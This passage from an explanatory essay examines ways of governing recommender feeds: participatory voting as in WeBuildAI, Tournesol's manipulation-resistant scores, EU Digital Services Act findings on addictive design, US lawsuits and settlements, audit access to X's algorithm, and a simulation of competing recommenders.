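A group can include residents and shopkeepers as well as users. The best-known working example comes from 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from donors and deliver it to organisations that need it. The fairest choice of organisation for a donation may not be the nearest one. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved build the algorithm that recommends which organisation should get each donation.

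They worked with about two dozen employees, donors, recipients and volunteers:

1. Each person chose between possible recipients for a donation, over and over.
2. A model learned from the answers how that person weighed the options. It allowed for some inconsistency, so that a person who usually preferred the needier organisation could occasionally choose the closer one.
3. When a new donation arrived, each person's model ranked the possible recipients on that person's behalf.
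4. The system combined the rankings with a Borda vote.

In a Borda vote with three options, each voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets none. Suppose nine models vote on where to send some bread:

| Number of models | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Food pantry | School | Shelter |
| 3 | Shelter | School | Food pantry |
| 2 | School | Shelter | Food pantry |

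The school wins the Borda vote with 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11 points, against 8 each for the pantry and the shelter. It is a compromise that no model ranked last. If only first choices had counted, the pantry would have won, although five of the nine models ranked it last.

According to the summary in We Count's *WeBuildAI*, the project made both the procedure and the distribution of food fairer. It also taught participants more about algorithms and exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been making decisions. Exposing such inconsistencies would be valuable at a company whose teams apply the same principle differently.

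But the result of a vote can depend on who draws up the options. If a second pantry next door is added, and every model ranks it just below the first, the four places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The first pantry now gets 17, the school 16, the shelter 13 and the second pantry 8, so the first pantry wins even though no model has changed how it ranks the original three. A company that let a panel vote on versions of its feed could influence the outcome in this way by submitting two near-copies of the version it preferred.

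*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues more broadly that adding up individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Its example is an algorithm that assigns students to schools. Parents can rank the schools on a list, but they can't use the ranking to say that the city should improve the worst schools instead. Similarly, people could vote on the weights in a feed without ever getting the chance to say that the feed shouldn't be endless.

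A panel should therefore be able to discuss the question and change it. For a large feed, a company or regulator could choose a few hundred people by lot, including some who don't use the product, and show them the evidence. They would be well placed to decide how much unhappiness is acceptable in order to keep struggling users informed, a question the invented team could not answer. The panel couldn't check millions of rankings, and its members would know less about feeds than the charity's volunteers know about delivering food.

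Tournesol, a website that recommends YouTube videos, asks volunteers to compare two videos at a time on criteria such as reliability. *Tournesol* (2021) explains that, for each criterion, an algorithm uses these comparisons to calculate each contributor's score for a video and a global score for that video. Visitors can set how much each criterion counts in their own recommendations, which combines group judgement with user control.

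The designers worked hard to make the scores difficult to manipulate. If nine people give a video 2 points and a tenth, who wants to promote it, gives it 100, the average is 11.8, but the median, or middle score, is still 2. A system that behaves more like the median gives people little reason to exaggerate.

*Solidago* (2022), which describes a later version of the scoring system, reports over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. On average, each user made about 19 comparisons and each video appears in about 11. This is a lot of volunteer work, but it covers a tiny part of YouTube. The volunteers are also unlikely to resemble YouTube's audience, since most viewers wouldn't volunteer to rate videos. Several active users welcomed the new scoring, but the developers hadn't systematically asked users for their opinions.

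### The state

A state can bind every company at once, including those that would never convene a panel. Prem and colleagues argue that where technology affects people's lives this much, its limits should come from democratic debate and not from companies or markets. The most developed attempt is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which places three main duties on recommenders:

- Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms of service. They have to say which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change them if the platform offers a choice.
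- Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their compliance.
- These very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed would qualify.

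A platform could satisfy the first duty by disclosing that it ranks videos by expected watch time. The third lets people opt out of personalized ranking, but the 2020 election experiments showed that a chronological feed isn't necessarily better for them. The duty to assess and reduce risks goes furthest and resembles a revision cycle overseen by a regulator, but the Act still doesn't specify what a company's objective should be.

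The European Commission has begun to use that duty against addictive design. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok was in breach, partly because endless new videos can push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In the two-selves model, this is a high value of p. The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped to earn in 2025. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists the features it objected to: infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations.

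A second finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerns the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission thinks these "rabbit holes" can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults, and it faults both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its efforts to reduce it. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

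In the United States, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits. On 25 March 2026, the Los Angeles jury that had heard Zuckerberg testify found that Meta and YouTube had harmed the young plaintiff (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta then appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, July 2026).

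The August settlement between Meta and the states was far larger. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) counts 52 attorneys general, including those of US territories and the District of Columbia, and puts the payment at up to $17.1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed to restrict teenagers' late-night access and limit their daily time on its apps. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) describes the daily limit as a "hard cap". A second Los Angeles trial began in late October, in a case brought by two teenagers who blamed social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

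These cases have changed products, or may soon do so, but they have mostly targeted features that a judge or regulator can see. A time limit for teenagers doesn't change the value formula or help adults who scroll late into the night. Enforcement is also slow. The EU adopted its law in 2022, and four years later the Commission still has only preliminary findings on addictive design.

A state can also regulate too strictly. To avoid being accused of leading users down "rabbit holes", a platform might demote every video about sadness, including those in which people with depression help each other. Governments also have their own interest in what citizens see. A minister who could order feeds to reduce distress might use that power to demote reports of the government's failures, on the grounds that they are distressing.

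### What outsiders can't see

Regulators, panels and users all depend on information that companies control. X has published more than any other large platform, but researchers still say they can't check its feed. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports their complaints about the January code release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said it gave a "pretense" of transparency, because people might think they could use the code for an audit when they couldn't.

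Some of what the researchers wanted has since appeared, including the weights that X had withheld "for security reasons". But an outsider who knows the weight on reports still needs the model's predictions to tell how far a given post will fall. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

The training code is also of limited use without the data. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted to see the data, because a model trained on biased data may make biased predictions regardless of the formula that uses them. X can't simply publish its users' viewing histories, but a regulator could let vetted researchers study them on the company's own computers. The Digital Services Act has a procedure for giving vetted researchers access to data.

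Thickstun noted that neural networks now make decisions that even X's engineers can't fully explain. Even an auditor with every file would have trouble predicting what the feed will show. But an auditor can learn which of two versions of a feed serves users better without understanding either model, if allowed to assign users to the versions at random and survey both groups. For most purposes, the right to run or inspect such an experiment is more useful than access to the source code.

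### Will a company keep a costly improvement?

An audit may show that a change makes people better off but reduces revenue. Facebook's record with angry reactions and reshares suggests that a company will keep such a change only if its headline metric doesn't fall much.

Rough sums show how large a penalty would have to be to change that calculation. Ortutay and Chan report that Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. If a better ranking reduced the time people spend on its apps by 1%, and revenue fell in proportion, Meta would lose about $2 billion a year. The $17.1 billion settlement equals more than eight years of that loss, so a company that expected such a penalty would do well to accept the change. If time fell by 7%, as it did on Facebook in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the loss would be $14 billion a year, and the settlement would equal less than 15 months of it.

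Revenue may not fall in proportion to time spent scrolling, since people who scroll less might give each advertisement more attention. Users who trust the feed may also stay longer. But judging by these sums, fines and lawsuits can make companies adopt cheap improvements and are less likely to make them adopt expensive ones, unless the penalties recur. Regulators could therefore start by looking for changes like the one to angry reactions, which cost the company almost nothing.

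Competition makes the problem worse, because if only Instagram tries to get teenagers off its app at bedtime, some of them will open TikTok instead. After the settlement, Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and the title of Bansal and Hendrix's analysis indicates that part of the deal depends on those competitors. A rule that binds every company would keep any of them from using competition as an excuse. It would also suit the students who wanted TikTok gone only if everyone else lost it too.

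### Can competition help?

Competition might have the opposite effect, if people can leave a bad recommender for a better one. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) tested this in a simulated society of 1,000 people. Each person either cooperates with their neighbours in a network or cheats them. Two cooperators gain 1 point each, and two cheats gain nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gains 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing well. They can also ask a recommender to replace a neighbour who cheats, and Carvalho counts these requests as engagement.

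A recommender that introduces people to cooperators is needed less, because satisfied people stop asking for new neighbours. Keeping people dissatisfied would therefore help a recommender whose objective is to get more requests. In the competition, people could also switch recommenders, again by copying neighbours who were doing better.

| Recommenders at the start | Cooperators at the end | Requests for new neighbours |
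|---|---|---|
| Engagement-seeking only | 6% | 71,000 |
| Helpful only | 52% | 35,000 |
| 90% engagement-seeking, 10% helpful | 47% | 418,000 |
| 90% no recommender, 10% engagement-seeking | 0% | 39,000 |
| 90% no recommender, 10% helpful | 36% | 225,000 |

Competition increased cooperation only when at least one competitor was helpful. In the third row, the helpful recommender started with a tenth of the users and ended with 56%, and cooperation rose almost to the level it reached when everyone used that recommender. In the fourth row, people without a recommender chose new neighbours from their neighbours' contacts. The engagement-seeking recommender lost users to this simple method, and nobody ended up cooperating.

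Carvalho calls this a toy experiment, and one simplification matters a lot for the comparison. The "engagement-seeking" recommender suggested people at random, because training one on so large a network would have taken too much computation. A system that had learned to keep people dissatisfied without losing them would have been harder to beat.

The simulated people also had two advantages over real ones. They could see which of their neighbours were better off, whereas Ana can't see whether Ben's feed is making him happier. They also kept their neighbours when they changed recommenders, whereas a student who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends there. Bluesky solves this second problem by letting people change feeds without changing networks. Prem and colleagues want to extend this separation, with one firm holding the posts and others competing to rank them. People still couldn't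 see whether other feeds were making their users happier. If they choose feeds as they choose videos, the padded series about fixing a tap could still beat the short one, so published results on regret would help them compare feeds.

Carvalho also warns of a "bait-and-switch" strategy, though the simulation didn't test it. A recommender might treat people well until most of them use it and then begin to exploit them, so a single good audit at launch wouldn't protect them.

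### The power to change moods

A system that can raise people's happiness can also lower it, or raise it for somebody else's benefit. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, hiding hostile posts and adding them pushed people's feelings in opposite directions. In a value formula, switching from one to the other would only require changing the sign of the weight on hostile posts.

The most likely misuse would exploit people without making them miserable. Suppose a platform can predict Ana's mood from hour to hour. It could sell advertisers the moments when she feels low and is most likely to buy something, then cheer her up with comedy clips so that she comes back tomorrow. Her average mood might even improve. Or it could calm users who are angry about a price rise, a data leak or a stolen election. A wellbeing survey wouldn't detect this, because people who don't know what the platform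 isn't showing them may honestly report that they feel fine.

This is why no measure of happiness can replace respect for autonomy. One test is whether users would object if they knew how the feed was influencing them. Ana would probably accept a feed that showed her fewer quarrels at her request, but she would be furious to learn about the advertisers.

Feeds already change people's moods, as the audit of Twitter found, so refusing to measure mood wouldn't remove the danger. Somebody has to measure these effects to notice them. An auditor can do this by surveying a random sample of users and publishing only the averages, whereas a ranking that optimises mood needs continuous predictions of every user's mood. The survey shows whether a feed is making people unhappy without letting anyone pick out Ana on a bad evening. A company that wants to predict individual moods should have to keep those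 predictions away from its advertising business, let users switch them off, and allow an outside auditor to inspect how it uses them.
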